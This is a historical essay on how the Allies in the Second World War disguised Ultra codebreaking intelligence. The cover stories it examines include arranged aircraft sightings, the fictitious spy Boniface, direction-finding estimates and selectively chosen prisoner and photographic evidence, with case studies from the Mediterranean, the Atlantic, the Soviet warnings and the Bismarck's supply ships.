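Choosing ships by their cargo made the cover story harder to maintain. A sighting by a search aircraft could explain how the bombers had found a ship, and a pilot could recognise a tanker by its shape. But a cargo ship with barrels of petrol in its hold looks much like one carrying flour. If the British had sunk only the cargo ships with fuel aboard, sightings could not have explained how they knew which ones to attack.

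Hinsley's percentages suggest that the pattern would have been hard to see at the time. The share of fuel lost was only eight percentage points higher than the share of all cargo lost. An Italian officer comparing the two figures over a fortnight could easily have attributed the difference to tankers being easy to spot, or to chance.

Neither Hinsley nor Stille describes the flights that found these particular ships. Hinsley's statement about the standard procedure would cover them, and he named the weeks before the battle of Alamein, which began in October, as one of the times when commanders followed it. But his statement is general and does not show that an aircraft flew over a given tanker at a given hour.

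Stille, drawing on the official history, reports that the British sank 48 ships carrying cargo to North Africa between June and October 1942, and that their intelligence had tracked all but two. The British may therefore have needed cover for attacks on about two ships a week. Since merchant ships often sailed together, even a small reconnaissance force could have made that many sightings.

Stille cites an Italian historian's conservative estimate that Ultra led to the loss of 86 merchant ships and nine warships in the whole campaign. Other ships that intelligence had tracked may have been sunk after patrols found them in ways that did not depend on a decrypt. Those sightings would have made the arranged ones more believable.

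### Practical limits

The British were short of aircraft for most of this period. By Stille's count, they had 119 aircraft to support naval operations in the whole Mediterranean in March 1942, including only 27 for medium- and short-range reconnaissance and eight for photography. Hinsley's three aircraft on Malta may refer to a different date or to one type, but both men describe a force much too small for its work. Every aircraft sent to find a known convoy could not look for something that Ultra had missed.

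A sighting achieved little if the British had nothing to attack with. Axis bombing had made Malta's airfields unusable by early 1942, and a large convoy in February and three more in March reached Tripoli unharmed, even though the British had precise intelligence about Axis shipping throughout those months.

Bad weather could stop the search, the strike or both. Panzer-Abwehr's military history blog post *The war at sea in November 1941* (2007) attributes a fall in sinkings by British aircraft that month to unfavourable conditions. Bad weather was a particular problem for cover because it did not stop the decrypts. If haze had hidden the Duisburg convoy on the afternoon of 8 November, Malta would still have known that it was at sea. The commander would have had to send another aircraft before dark, let the convoy pass, or attack without a sighting and hope to explain the attack in some other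 way, as in the story of a convoy from Naples that left no time for a sighting.

The interval between sighting and strike had to be long enough for the enemy to connect the two, but short enough that the convoy was still near its reported position. At nine knots, a convoy could be anywhere within 18 nautical miles of that position after two hours, and within 72 after eight. Bombers from Malta could follow a sighting quickly, but Force K needed most of the night, so it depended much more on the convoy keeping to its reported course.

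The search aircraft also warned convoys that they had been seen, which gave them good reason to change course, and sometimes they escaped. On 20 November 1941, a convoy of four ships turned back, under air attack and fearing Force K. The British still gained something, because supplies returned to Italy were of no immediate use to Rommel.

A change of course was harder to deal with if the convoy carried on to Africa. Even if Bletchley read the order setting the new course, the commander needed a second sighting to explain an attack along it. If the convoy had turned after dark, he might have to wait until morning for that sighting, and by then the convoy could be close to Tripoli.

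## How were decrypts passed off as spies' reports?

The enemy could attribute an attack to a search aircraft, but the British also had to explain to their own ministries and headquarters how they knew so much about the German forces. In the first years of the war, they attributed the intelligence to spies. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), which ran Britain's agents abroad, was the obvious channel because it already issued agents' reports and its head, Brigadier Stewart Menzies, was also responsible for Bletchley.

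### Boniface and the language of the reports

Tony Sale, the original curator of the museum at Bletchley, writes in *Virtual Wartime Bletchley Park* that the first Enigma decrypts went as English text to SIS headquarters in London, which issued them as agents' reports in its CX series.

The British attributed the decrypts to an imaginary spy called Boniface, and Churchill used that name for the decrypts themselves. Boniface supposedly ran a network of agents throughout Germany, which made it easier to believe that his reports could draw on papers from an airfield, a supply office and an army headquarters in the same week. The British mostly wrote in a spy's name, but they sometimes wrote to imaginary spies too. According to one story, they sent a message to an invented agent in Naples.

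Hodder Education's *Alan Turing 1912–54*, an article for school students, presents Boniface as a story invented partly to hide the codebreaking from the Americans. The story can have fooled only some Americans, and not for long, because USCIB dates codebreaking cooperation between Britain and the United States from early 1941.

At Bletchley, a section called Hut 3 turned German army and air force decrypts into reports. Its staff filled gaps in the German text, translated it and added notes. They also removed any sign that it was a radio message. They never wrote of a "message" or a "signal", only of a communication that "source" had found or seen. They had to be more careful with anything they learned from the transmission itself. If radio evidence showed that a text came from Army Group G, for instance, they wrote that source believed the document had originated there.

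Suppose a German fighter group radios on the 11th that it has fuel for two days and needs more by the 14th. Static drowns out the signature, but the call sign identifies the sender. The disguised report would say that a source had seen a communication about the group's fuel on the 11th, and that he believed it came from the group but could not read the signature. This keeps the facts about the fuel while presenting the static as bad handwriting and the call sign identification as a spy's opinion.

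The cover story could hide how a single report had reached London, but not how many reports there were or how quickly they came. Some readers must have wondered how the source was so well informed.

### An example from April 1941

In one case, enough background survives to compare the original report with its reworded version. Gilbert (2011), Churchill's official biographer, quotes a letter of 30 March 1941 in which Churchill discussed a decrypt, numbered JQ/803/T2, with Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary. Four days later, Churchill sent the same news to Stalin to warn him that Hitler was preparing to break the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union.

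| | To Eden, 30 March | To Stalin, 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A numbered report that Menzies was sending on | "A trusted agent" |
| What the Germans did | Moved three of "the five panthers" towards "the Bear" once they were sure of Yugoslavia | Began moving three of five Panzer divisions from Romania to southern Poland once they thought they had Yugoslavia |
| What happened next | The coup in Belgrade caused them to halt the orders for the northward move | They countermanded the movement as soon as they heard of the revolution |
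| What it meant | The orders and counter-orders revealed large designs in both the south-east and the east | Stalin would "readily appreciate the significance of these facts" |

In his telegram to Stalin, Churchill kept the number of divisions, the direction and the timing, because the warning depended on them. He left out his own reasoning and most mentions of orders, so Stalin read mainly about tanks that had set off and then stopped. A spy such as a railway official in Romania could have learned this by counting the trains, knowing where they were going and hearing that they had been cancelled. Churchill Archives Centre (1941) lists the telegram as one for Sir Stafford Cripps, the British ambassador in Moscow, to deliver to Stalin personally.

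The next day Churchill warned General Simovitch, the new Yugoslav leader, that German forces were gathering against his country. No single agent could have seen everything in that message, so Churchill named more than one source. He attributed news of aircraft leaving France to "our agents there" and news of bombers leaving Tripoli to the intelligence staff of the British army in Africa. Gilbert writes that all of it came from the German Air Force's Enigma.

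### Three kinds of reader

Day to day, the disguise affected British officials who were not authorised to receive Ultra. Brigadier Tiltman told USCIB's reviewers that the disguised reports had reached three groups of officials.

Some recipients knew the real source and used the intelligence properly. Others had not been officially told but guessed correctly. Tiltman recalled that these men sometimes used the reports improperly, and that Bletchley considered them a danger because it had no control over them. The rest had not been told and lacked the imagination to guess, so they threw the reports away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

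An officer who guessed that a spy's report was really a decrypt was dangerous because he believed the report and would want to act on it, but nobody had told him to arrange reconnaissance first or to keep exact times out of his orders. He also had not promised to keep the codebreaking secret. Bletchley could not correct him without confirming his guess, so the only real remedy was to clear him for Ultra, which let another person into the secret.

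Officers who threw the reports away judged reasonably from the evidence they had, because agents pass on rumours and some invent things for money. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an officer puts the chance of an attack on his sector at one in ten. In his experience, agents are only one and a half times as likely to predict an attack when one is coming as when none is. An agent's warning raises his estimate to about 14 per cent, and he probably does nothing. If he knew that the warning came from the enemy's own orders, and that such orders were a hundred times as likely to turn up before a real attack as at other times, his estimate would rise to about 92 per cent.

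A warning had the same wording whether it was credited to a spy or to a decrypt, but most of its value to an officer lay in knowing its source, which the cover story hid. SIS could have vouched more strongly for Boniface, the invented spy, so that fewer people ignored his reports. But a spy who was always right would have led more readers to guess that the reports came from decrypts.

Churchill worried that even a commander-in-chief might underrate a decrypt. On 4 May 1941 he pointed one out to General Wavell, who commanded in the Middle East, and added that he presumed Wavell realised the "authoritative character of this information". He also asked Menzies for the translated text of a decrypt instead of the usual summary, because he found it "more impressive than paraphrase". Unlike a summary, the text showed that the Germans themselves had written that their forces outside Tobruk were exhausted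 and had orders not to advance beyond Sollum without permission.

According to Sale, commanders in the field disregarded the first Enigma reports because they did not believe agents. He gives no particular case, but Tiltman's recollection makes the claim plausible. In his 1992 lecture at King's College London, Hinsley said the British made no practical use of decrypts in Norway and in the last phase of the battle in France in 1940 because they lacked secure procedures for sending them out and the expertise to use them. Both explanations may be right, and if Hinsley's is, telling commanders the true source would not have been enough to get the decrypts used.

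### When did the disguise end?

The British adopted the codeword Ultra in June 1941, but USCIB's reviewers wrote that the disguise of decrypts as agents' reports ended only by late 1943. The disguise continued because the codeword only showed authorised recipients how to handle a paper, and anyone outside the secret still had to be told that the intelligence came from a spy. A decrypt of 15 July 1941 still carried an SIS-style reference, CX/MSS/59/T10.

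The disguise became less necessary as more commanders were authorised to receive Ultra. By May 1943 the headquarters that received it had cleared officers and written rules. The reviewers, however, wrote that the British had apparently dropped the disguise for "political reasons", which they did not explain, and not because it had failed as cover. They seem to have relied on what Tiltman remembered about eight years later, so the date is approximate.

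The general practice of issuing high-grade decrypts as the work of spies had ended by late 1943, but parts of the fiction lasted longer. Hut 3 went on writing about "source" throughout the war. American officers used agents' reports in briefing the French First Army. The name Boniface also remained in use in Churchill's office. The National Archives' catalogue entry *BONIFACE reports* (1945) covers papers passed to him on 29 April 1945, less than two weeks before the war in Europe ended.

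### Warnings to Moscow

Stalin did not acknowledge the telegram of April 1941. Over the following weeks Eden gave further warnings to Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London. The most detailed reached Moscow on 10 June and, according to Gilbert, identified all the German units on the Soviet frontier. According to USCIB's review, Britain and the United States had also agreed to pass on a warning from Japanese diplomatic decrypts.

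Stalin believed none of it. Coldspur's *Sonia's Radio*, a series of posts on a history blog, describes him as treating such warnings, whatever their source, as attempts to break up his pact with Hitler. The disguise therefore probably did not make him doubt Churchill, though it can hardly have helped, since he had no way to check the word of an unnamed British agent.

Two days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June, Menzies asked Churchill whether he should send Stalin summaries of the decrypts about the Eastern Front without revealing their source. Churchill agreed, "providing no risks are run". In the first week of July, Bletchley learned from Enigma that the Germans were reading some Soviet air force messages around Leningrad and Soviet naval signals in the Baltic. If a Soviet headquarters repeated a British report by radio, the Germans might read that too, so the cover story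 had to convince them as well as the Soviets.

The British Military Mission in Moscow delivered the reports. On instructions from London, its head, General Mason-MacFarlane, told the Russians that Britain had a well-placed source in Berlin who occasionally saw operational plans and documents. According to Coldspur's summary of Hinsley's official history, the Mission was also supposed to ask the Soviets not to mention by radio that they were getting intelligence from Britain.

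Menzies watched for details that could not plausibly have come from a spy in Berlin. The decrypt of 15 July covered German operations around Smolensk the next day, including plans to envelop the Soviet forces and bomb the railways behind them. Churchill was pressing him to send Moscow as much as possible. Menzies replied that no agent could have learned this about the 16th, and that sending it unaltered would endanger the source. He arranged for the War Office to mix the gist with other material.

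Menzies also refused to give the Russians detailed identifications of German units. He argued that the Russians knew they could not have supplied anything similar from the Western Front, and would wonder how the British had done it. If Gilbert is right about the list of 10 June, Menzies was now being stricter than the British had been before the invasion. Leaving out these details made the reports safer, but would have made them less useful to Soviet generals who needed to know which divisions they faced.

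An invented agent also had to remain consistent. In September 1942 Churchill warned Stalin about German naval plans for the Caspian Sea and credited "the same source" that had warned him of the invasion a year and a half earlier. The agent who had supposedly known about tanks in Romania now also had to know which port the Germans had chosen as their base, and that they meant to send about twenty craft there by rail. That knowledge was plausible for someone with access to plans in Berlin, but not for a railway official.

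Accounts differ on how long Britain kept supplying Stalin with intelligence from decrypts. Gilbert writes that Churchill kept Stalin informed "without fail or delay". Hinsley wrote that the telegrams based on high-grade decrypts "dwindled to a trickle" in the summer of 1942, after the British tired of getting little in return. According to Coldspur, the mission learned on 15 November 1942 that London was ending the distribution, although a few important summaries still followed. Gilbert's example of a warning in spring 1943 about the coming German offensive at Kursk could be one of these exceptions. Hinsley had worked through the intelligence files, so his account is safer to rely on.

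Menzies told Churchill that the Russians had accepted the story of the source in Berlin. If so, they did not believe it for the whole war. Soviet spies inside British intelligence, including John Cairncross at Bletchley, gave Moscow decrypts and told it that Bletchley was reading Enigma. Moscow could compare the decrypts with the official reports and see how much the British were leaving out. Coldspur thinks this made Moscow more suspicious of the British. The cover story could still protect Ultra from the Germans. If they had read a Soviet message about a British source in Berlin, they would have had reason to suspect a traitor on their own staff before they suspected their ciphers.

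### Did the Lucy ring carry Ultra?

"Lucy" was Rudolf Roessler, an informant in Lucerne who began supplying a Soviet spy network in Switzerland in September 1942. Alexander Radó ran the network, and Alexander Foote, an Englishman, was one of its radio operators. Roessler's reports on German plans were so good that several writers have concluded they came from Bletchley. On this theory, SIS used real spies as cover instead of an invented one, feeding decrypts to the ring because Moscow would trust its own spies more than it trusted the British mission.

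Malcolm Muggeridge, a former SIS officer, published the theory in January 1967 in a review of a book about the ring by two French writers, Accoce and Quet, who later admitted making up part of it. As Coldspur recounts, Muggeridge wrote that he had once put the idea to Foote, who looked startled and changed the subject. Three weeks later he conceded that it was "only a suggestion". In 1968 he stated it as fact, and in 1973 he wrote that Foote himself had told him. Foote had reportedly died in the 1950s, so he could not have told Muggeridge anything new between the first version and the last.

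Victor Cavendish-Bentinck is a better witness, because he chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversaw British intelligence during the war. In 1986 his biographer wrote that the British had leaked important information through SIS to known Soviet agents in neutral countries, "particularly Switzerland". Cavendish-Bentinck presumably approved the statement. But it was written more than forty years after the events and does not mention Roessler or identify any message.

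Hinsley wrote in the second volume of the official history, in 1981, that there was "no truth" in the claim that the British had used the Lucy ring to send intelligence to Moscow. Coldspur, who favours the claim, complains that Hinsley offered no document to prove his denial. That is a fair criticism, but it would be hard to find a document proving that something never happened. Supporters of the claim should have an easier task, since a single order or an account of one delivery would help them, but they have relied on memories and coincidences.

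One such coincidence is that Roessler joined the ring just as the British were sending less through their mission. Hinsley attributes the decline to the Soviets giving too little in return, which would explain it without a secret channel. Another argument is that reports from Switzerland resembled those from Soviet spies in London, as Pavel Sudoplatov, a senior Soviet intelligence officer, recalled. But two well-informed sources on the same German army would resemble each other anyway. Sudoplatov also said the Swiss reports were more detailed than those the British supplied. This fits the theory poorly, because Menzies had deliberately removed such details from what he gave Moscow.

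The ring would also have been a dangerous way to send Ultra. It passed its reports to Moscow by radio, and the Germans were trying to find its transmitters. They pressed the Swiss authorities, who arrested the operators in late 1943. The British distrusted Soviet ciphers so much that they did not want Moscow even to mention British intelligence by radio. Putting detailed decrypts into the radio traffic of Soviet spies would have been much riskier.

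Hinsley was therefore probably right, although nobody has established where Roessler did get his information. A CIA study credited sources in Germany, partly because of names Roessler reportedly gave a friend shortly before he died, but it could only speculate about how their reports reached him in Switzerland.

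## Which other sources were given the credit?

Later in the war, fewer decrypts went out as the work of Boniface, the invented spy, but officers outside the secret still needed some explanation for what their headquarters knew. Staffs could credit real sources instead. At sea they cited direction finding (D/F), and on land they cited air photographs, prisoners' statements and Y, the interception of enemy radio for intelligence from its lower-grade codes and traffic patterns. These sources produced genuine reports every day, so one more report attracted little attention.

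### Direction finding in the Atlantic

According to USCIB, the Navy gave American commanders hunting U-boats in the Atlantic specific targets, presented as estimates of U-boat positions "ostensibly based on D/F [direction-finding] fixes". The commanders at sea received no decrypts.

An estimate was convenient cover because it combined everything the staff knew without showing the source of each part. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) lists Kenneth Knowles as head of the Atlantic Section of Combat Intelligence on the US fleet commander's staff. He had learned the work in London from Rodger Winn, who tracked U-boats for the Admiralty. According to HistoryNet, Winn called his estimates "useful fictions", meaning educated guesses about where the U-boats were and what they would do next. Knowles set up a smaller tracking room in Washington after he returned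 in December 1942.

Shore stations could take bearings on a U-boat whenever it used its radio, but at ocean distances a small error in a bearing could put the resulting position, or fix, far from the U-boat. For example, an error of one degree moves the bearing line by about 26 miles at a range of 1,500 miles.

The US Navy checked its direction-finding fixes against the positions that U-boats gave in their own transmissions, a comparison that would have depended on decrypts. *Accuracy Studies of High Frequency Direction Finding Fixes* covers April 1943 to April 1945 and gives a median error of 82 miles. Half the fixes were at least that close to the U-boat, but a circle of that radius covers about 21,000 square miles of sea. The average error was 109.4 miles because some very poor fixes raised it.

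The stations obtained a D/F fix on 76 per cent of the transmissions that gave a position, and a decrypt could show how far to correct each fix. For the rest, there was no fix, but Ultra could still supply a position. If the Navy sent out that position as a D/F estimate, the cover story was entirely false.

A commander who received a corrected estimate would not necessarily have found its accuracy odd, because after seeing a few D/F fixes he would have been used to finding U-boats closer to the fix than expected. The D/F officer graded each fix by its likely error. About 25 per cent of the grades were right, and about 85 per cent of fixes were at least as accurate as their grade, so roughly 60 per cent were more accurate than the officer had claimed.

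From February 1944, the D/F officer also had to consult a colleague in another section, OP-20-GI-A, before he settled on a fix. Over the next fifteen months, these consultations led to suggested changes in 21 per cent of fixes, and 80 per cent of the changes were improvements. If the colleagues knew the U-boats' movements from Ultra, which seems likely, the fixes themselves were partly based on decrypts. But the colleagues cannot always have known the correct position, because one change in five failed to improve the fix.

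The direction-finding (D/F) story could explain why aircraft were searching a large area of ocean, but not why a force went straight to one spot. It also became less useful with time, because a U-boat moving at ten knots could be 100 nautical miles away ten hours after it transmitted. D/F could not explain how anyone had found a U-boat that had kept radio silence, or had known where it would be the following week.

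The loss of the supply submarine U-118 shows how these limits applied. On 31 May 1943, U-boat headquarters radioed the position where U-118 was to refuel other boats. On 12 June, the task group of the American carrier *Bogue* found and sank it on the surface. *German Intelligence on Allied Convoys in the Atlantic*, an American naval study, puts the sinking within six miles of the rendezvous, although the coordinates it prints are nearly nine nautical miles apart. A D/F fix might have brought the carrier into the area, but the study mentions no transmission from U-118 near the rendezvous.

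The study offers another explanation, that the task group was protecting a convoy the Germans had failed to notice and met U-118 on its return sweep. The study does not claim that a decrypt sent the carrier there. If one did, the convoy was better cover than D/F, because it gave the carrier a reason to be in the area whether or not a U-boat had used its radio.

Direction finding (D/F) was a more convincing explanation close to a convoy. According to Fandom's military history wiki, the Allies began fitting D/F sets to convoy escorts in 1942, and these gave much more accurate fixes than distant shore stations. An escort that heard a U-boat transmitting just over the horizon could attack it quickly without help from Ultra.

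People in the US Navy generally credited excellent direction-finding (D/F) for the success against U-boats, while the Germans suspected new detection devices. Wartime sailors had reason to give D/F too much credit because they did not know about Ultra. D/F probably did deserve some of the credit, which later readers may underestimate because they know about Ultra. In *Shore High-Frequency Direction-Finding in the Battle of the Atlantic*, Erskine (2004) calls shore D/F an undervalued intelligence asset.

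### Slang in the Pacific

The American messages to submarines in the Pacific disguised the source of their information through wording more than by crediting a false source. A literal translation of a Japanese signal might have kept formal phrases and an order of items that a Japanese officer could recognise. An American officer who rewrote it in slang made it sound like his own conclusion.

If the Japanese had solved one of these messages, they could still have compared the place and time with their own convoy orders, despite the slang. The secure cipher and the limit on who aboard the submarine could see the message were therefore the main protection. The slang was more useful against a curious officer on board or an enemy who obtained only part of the text.

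### How an intercept became an order

On land, Ultra normally went no lower than army headquarters and Y no lower than corps. In May 1943, an Allied Force Headquarters order on Y explained how to get information to the troops below.

The enemy knew that the Allies were intercepting its plain-language and low-grade messages, but not how much they learned or which of its codes they could read. Y was suitable as cover for Ultra because the enemy expected the Allies to get something from it. But Y also needed its own cover, to hide how successful it was.

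Corps headquarters could pass intercepted information to a division in a high-grade cipher or through a liaison officer. Units further forward often had no such cipher, so the information was to reach them as an order wherever possible. For example, if an intercept revealed that an enemy unit on a hill would withdraw at dusk, and the commander wanted to stop it, he was to tell his troops to keep close contact with the enemy and to attack if they saw signs of withdrawal. The troops could then act on what they saw themselves, and an enemy who captured the order would find no mention of dusk.

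Some orders did not need to include any intelligence. For example, a commander who learned that an enemy battalion was running out of ammunition could order an attack without mentioning the shortage.

In another example, when intercepts suggested that two groups of German tanks were working together on one flank, the commander was to say that photographs showed more tanks than expected, "nearer 70 than 50". The guidance did not require anyone to have taken the photographs. It advised officers speaking by radio telephone to write down what they were going to say and keep to the script, because the enemy was assumed to hear every conversation.

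Officers had been free to dismiss Boniface's reports, but they had to carry out an order whether or not they knew the reason for it. Allied Force Headquarters argued that the source of a piece of information could be only "a matter of interest" to anyone not evaluating it. This was reasonable for a platoon told to watch a hill, but less so for a staff officer who had to decide how much to trust a report.

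### Making the right guess from Y

Higher staffs had to write estimates of the enemy for other officers to use, so they needed a source they could name. In one of the reports that USCIB's reviewers reproduced, the Ultra officer at the US Ninth Air Force, which operated over western Europe, described how his headquarters used Y for this purpose.

Soon after German jets began operating on the Western Front, the Y staff noticed that whenever they detected jets, conventional fighters were also in the air. The fighters stayed behind the lines, and Y did not show what they were doing there. Ultra revealed that they were protecting the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. The staff could then issue this explanation as a "guess".

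The guess fitted the evidence from Y, and an officer who checked the intercepts would have found that the two types of aircraft did fly at the same times. The staff's only invention may have been to call the explanation a guess. They concealed why they had chosen it over the others.

The Y staff used the same method to locate units. Direction finding (D/F) could place a German air unit in a general area, but seldom at a particular airfield when several were close together. When Ultra identified the airfield, the Y staff presented this as "another accurate 'guess'". In January 1945, when the Germans moved many fighter units east to meet the Russian offensive, the Y staff could see which base areas had gone quiet and reasonably deduce which units had left. Ultra let them identify those units with more confidence and precision.

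When a decrypt showed that a unit had moved, the staff looked for signs of the move in Y so that they could publish the news, and when Y suggested a move, they checked the decrypts. The Ultra officer wrote that Ultra influenced the Y staff's opinions almost every day in the last year, and that without it many of those opinions would never "have been risked at all".

Y was good cover partly because it was often ambiguous. In those cases the staff needed Ultra to interpret it, but it contained enough relevant information for them to credit it with the answer.

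### Prisoners and photographs

A mistake over two French place names shows how the method worked with other sources. The story comes from a summary of American Ultra officers' reports in the records of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

During the Normandy campaign, a captured German fighter pilot said that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The intelligence officer who received the report was not authorised to see Ultra. He knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, so he recommended bombing Lessay. At the next higher headquarters, the Ultra officer remembered a decrypt that placed a fighter unit on landing grounds at Essay and Lonrai. He also knew from Ultra that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay and dug trenches across it.

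His headquarters called off the attack on Lessay and ordered photographs of the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed landing grounds at Essay and Lonrai, and a third at Barville that had not yet appeared in Ultra. Aircraft attacked all three the next day.

Anyone who later examined the evidence would have found a truthful prisoner and genuine photographs. The staff had used Ultra only to decide that they should believe the prisoner. While looking for a cover story, they also found an airfield they had not known about.

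According to the NSA summary, Ultra officers could not always find cover for including a true item in an intelligence summary, but they could often get a false one removed. One officer added notes to his army's regular reports. In these notes he used only the open information he knew to be correct, then filled some gaps with Ultra, which he presented as speculation or reasoning.

Officers who handled Ultra also had to explain their own knowledge. At one American tactical air command, the Ultra officer posed as an expert on the German air force. His colleagues sent him everything other sources produced on the subject, and he used it to write articles for the daily intelligence report. *Use of Ultra at 12th Army Group* (Murnane and Orr, 1945) describes a section that combined Ultra with all other intelligence under the unremarkable name of the Estimates and Appreciations Group.

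A document could be heavily influenced by Ultra without appearing to be connected to it. Eisenhower's headquarters circulated a weekly list of German fuel, ammunition and equipment dumps to attack. The Ultra officer at the First Tactical Air Force noticed that the list was almost completely reliable and changed quickly in response to new decrypts, but nobody at his headquarters regarded it as Ultra intelligence.

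### Five divisions instead of one

Sometimes Ultra was the only source showing that a German division was on its way to the front. According to an American who visited the Mediterranean headquarters, the staffs could then say that photographs suggested the move, or that a prisoner had placed the division in a certain area, but only if the photographs or the prisoner's statement were genuine.

If they had neither, they could point out that the Germans had lost many men in that sector and would probably send reinforcements. They then named the five divisions known to be available, including the one Ultra had identified. Once a less secret source confirmed the move, they could name the right division openly.

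An enemy who captured such an estimate would have learned very little, because any competent staff could have listed the available divisions. But Allied officers who had only the estimate knew that reinforcements were likely without knowing which of the listed divisions, armoured or infantry, were actually coming. The First Allied Airborne Army dealt with this by writing two estimates of German air strength for each planned operation. The general staff saw the one based on Ultra, while corps commanders and divisional intelligence officers received another in more general terms.

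Air commanders could also disguise their use of Ultra through their choice of targets. In March 1945, a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium field howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The Allies had known about the factories but not their importance. The Ninth Air Force destroyed them within hours and bombed two or more similar targets nearby as cover.

The requirement that photographs and prisoners be genuine was stricter than the 1943 guidance on Y, which had let commanders mention photographs that might not exist. This may be because Ultra was more important. The audience was also different, since another headquarters could ask to see a photograph, which troops at the front could hardly do.

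### The French First Army

The French First Army fought under the American-led Sixth Army Group, but its officers were not allowed to know about Ultra. When a decrypt contained something urgent for them, the American Ultra officer and a colleague could usually "concoct an approximately correct story" from agents' reports, air reconnaissance and other sources. The army group then passed the story to the French intelligence staff.

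The Ultra officer's wording leaves some doubt about how much he invented. He may have assembled real reports that pointed to a similar conclusion, or credited an agent with something the agent had never said. "Approximately correct" also suggests that the French sometimes received less accurate information than Ultra could have provided. But the officer wrote that such cases were comparatively rare, and that the French benefited mainly from the army group's better general intelligence.

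The French did not trust that intelligence at first. According to the Ultra officer, they protested indignantly for about six months because the Americans estimated the opposing German forces at about a quarter of the French army's strength instead of four times its strength. He may have exaggerated for effect, but the disagreement was clearly large.

The NSA summary says that agents persistently reported large German forces in and behind the Colmar pocket, an area west of the Rhine that the French and Americans were trying to clear. Ultra contradicted these reports. Because much of what the agents said was wrong, the Americans could not simply select the agents' reports that supported the right answer. They had to ask the French to accept an estimate without seeing the best evidence for it.

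The French eventually became fairly confident in the American estimates, presumably because events bore them out. A good record could thus make up for the missing source, but it could also make someone wonder how the Americans were so often right. Major de Chiselle, a French liaison officer in the army group's intelligence section, could see that it had a locked room and that generals visited every day. The Ultra officer thought de Chiselle had a fairly shrewd idea of what was going on but was too much of a gentleman to ask.

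### Invented and selected evidence

Invented evidence was easier to expose. If a report claimed that aerial photographs showed seventy tanks, a sceptical officer could ask to see the photographs. He could also ask which prisoner had named a division, or whether direction-finding stations had picked up a U-boat's signal. One check might show that the story was false, although it would not reveal that the true source was a decrypt.

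If the staff had used Ultra to choose among real pieces of evidence, those checks would reveal nothing wrong. The photographs existed, the prisoner had made the statement, and the report described the intercepts accurately. A sceptic would have to notice that the staff kept choosing the right interpretation when the evidence allowed several.

Even that would be hard to prove. An analyst who normally chose correctly eight times out of ten would be right ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. If someone reading decrypts was always right, ten correct guesses would raise the odds of hidden help over skill only about ninefold. The sceptic would also have to know which other interpretations had been possible and later find out which was true.

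Selection was therefore the safer method, but staffs could use it only when suitable evidence existed. Its timing could also arouse suspicion. Early one morning, a decrypt revealed a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. An American air headquarters ordered a reconnaissance flight that included the woods, and the pilot did see the vehicles. Fighter-bombers then attacked, and by the end of the day the Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles. The sighting explained the attack, but an investigator would still have to ask why the headquarters had sent a pilot to look there that morning.

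## When was the cover thin or missing?

The headquarters that bombed the woods near Marburg had time to send a pilot over them first. In other cases the Allies acted on Ultra with no sighting to explain the attack, or made so many accurate attacks within a few weeks that luck was a poor explanation.

### The *Bismarck*'s supply ships, June 1941

The German battleship *Bismarck* and the cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left for the Atlantic in May 1941 to raid merchant shipping. They would be far from any German port, so the German navy sent other ships ahead to support them. *The Atlantic Operation of the Bismarck-Prinz Eugen Battlegroup*, a narrative of the voyage, lists seven: the scouts *Gonzenheim* and *Kota Pinang*, the tankers *Belchen*, *Lothringen*, *Esso Hamburg* and *Friedrich Breme*, and the supply ship *Spichern*. Such ships waited at prearranged points where other ships rarely went.

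The British sank the *Bismarck* on 27 May. By then they had captured an Enigma machine from the submarine U-110 and cipher documents from German weather ships, according to the Naval Submarine League. The captured settings let Bletchley read the navy's June messages quickly, including those that gave the supply ships' positions. In three weeks the Royal Navy caught nine ships that were supporting the *Bismarck*, other raiders or U-boats. Standard chronologies of the naval war give these dates:

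| Date in June 1941 | German ship | British ships involved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Belchen* | Cruisers *Aurora* and *Kenya* |
| 4 | *Gedania* | Boarding vessel *Marsdale* |
| 4 | *Gonzenheim* | Armed merchant cruiser *Esperance Bay*, then larger warships |
| 4 | *Esso Hamburg* | Cruiser *London* and a destroyer |
| 5 | *Egerland* | *London* and a destroyer |
| 12 | *Friedrich Breme* | Cruiser *Sheffield* |
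| 15 | *Lothringen* | Cruiser *Dunedin*, with carrier aircraft |
| 21 | *Babitonga* | *London* |
| 23 | *Alstertor* | *Marsdale* and destroyers |

By 15 June the Germans had lost five of the seven ships they had sent into the Atlantic for the *Bismarck*.

The Admiralty publicly attributed its interception of German supply ships to chance. Waikato Times' *Vessels Sunk* (1941), a New Zealand newspaper report, carried the Admiralty's announcement of 6 June that British forces had "encountered" three supply ships and an armed trawler after the action against the *Bismarck*. Another press report, *Bismarck's Supply Vessels*, presented this as a further success for the forces that had sunk the battleship. The story was plausible for the first few days, since much of the British fleet had been searching the Atlantic for the *Bismarck* and might well have run into her tankers. It did not explain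 why British cruisers were still finding German ships more than two weeks after she sank.

Many histories of naval codebreaking say that the Admiralty saw this danger and planned to leave *Gedania* and *Gonzenheim* alone, but that British crews unaware of the plan met both ships by chance on 4 June.

Sparing two ships could have made a broken cipher look considerably less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary patrols would find one ship in ten and a navy reading the enemy's messages would find nine in ten. Each loss would then multiply the odds of a broken cipher, as against luck, by nine, and each survival would divide them by nine. Two survivals instead of two losses would have reduced those odds by a factor of 6,561. The true effect would have been smaller because the losses were not independent. For instance, papers captured from one ship could have led the British to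 the next.

The types of British ship involved give some support to the story that the Admiralty meant to spare *Gedania* and *Gonzenheim*. Cruisers caught most of the ships on the list, but *Marsdale* and *Esperance Bay* were converted merchant ships on ordinary patrol and escort work, and were more likely to meet a German tanker by accident. This evidence is weak, because *Marsdale* also helped to catch *Alstertor*, which nobody claims the Admiralty meant to spare. A British interrogation report reproduced by the U-boat Archive names *Gedania* and *Gonzenheim* among seven supply ships whose crews the British had questioned, which confirms that the two were lost but not that anyone had planned to let them go. The story is probably true, since it would be an odd thing to invent about two particular ships, but an Admiralty order leaving them out of the search would be much better evidence.

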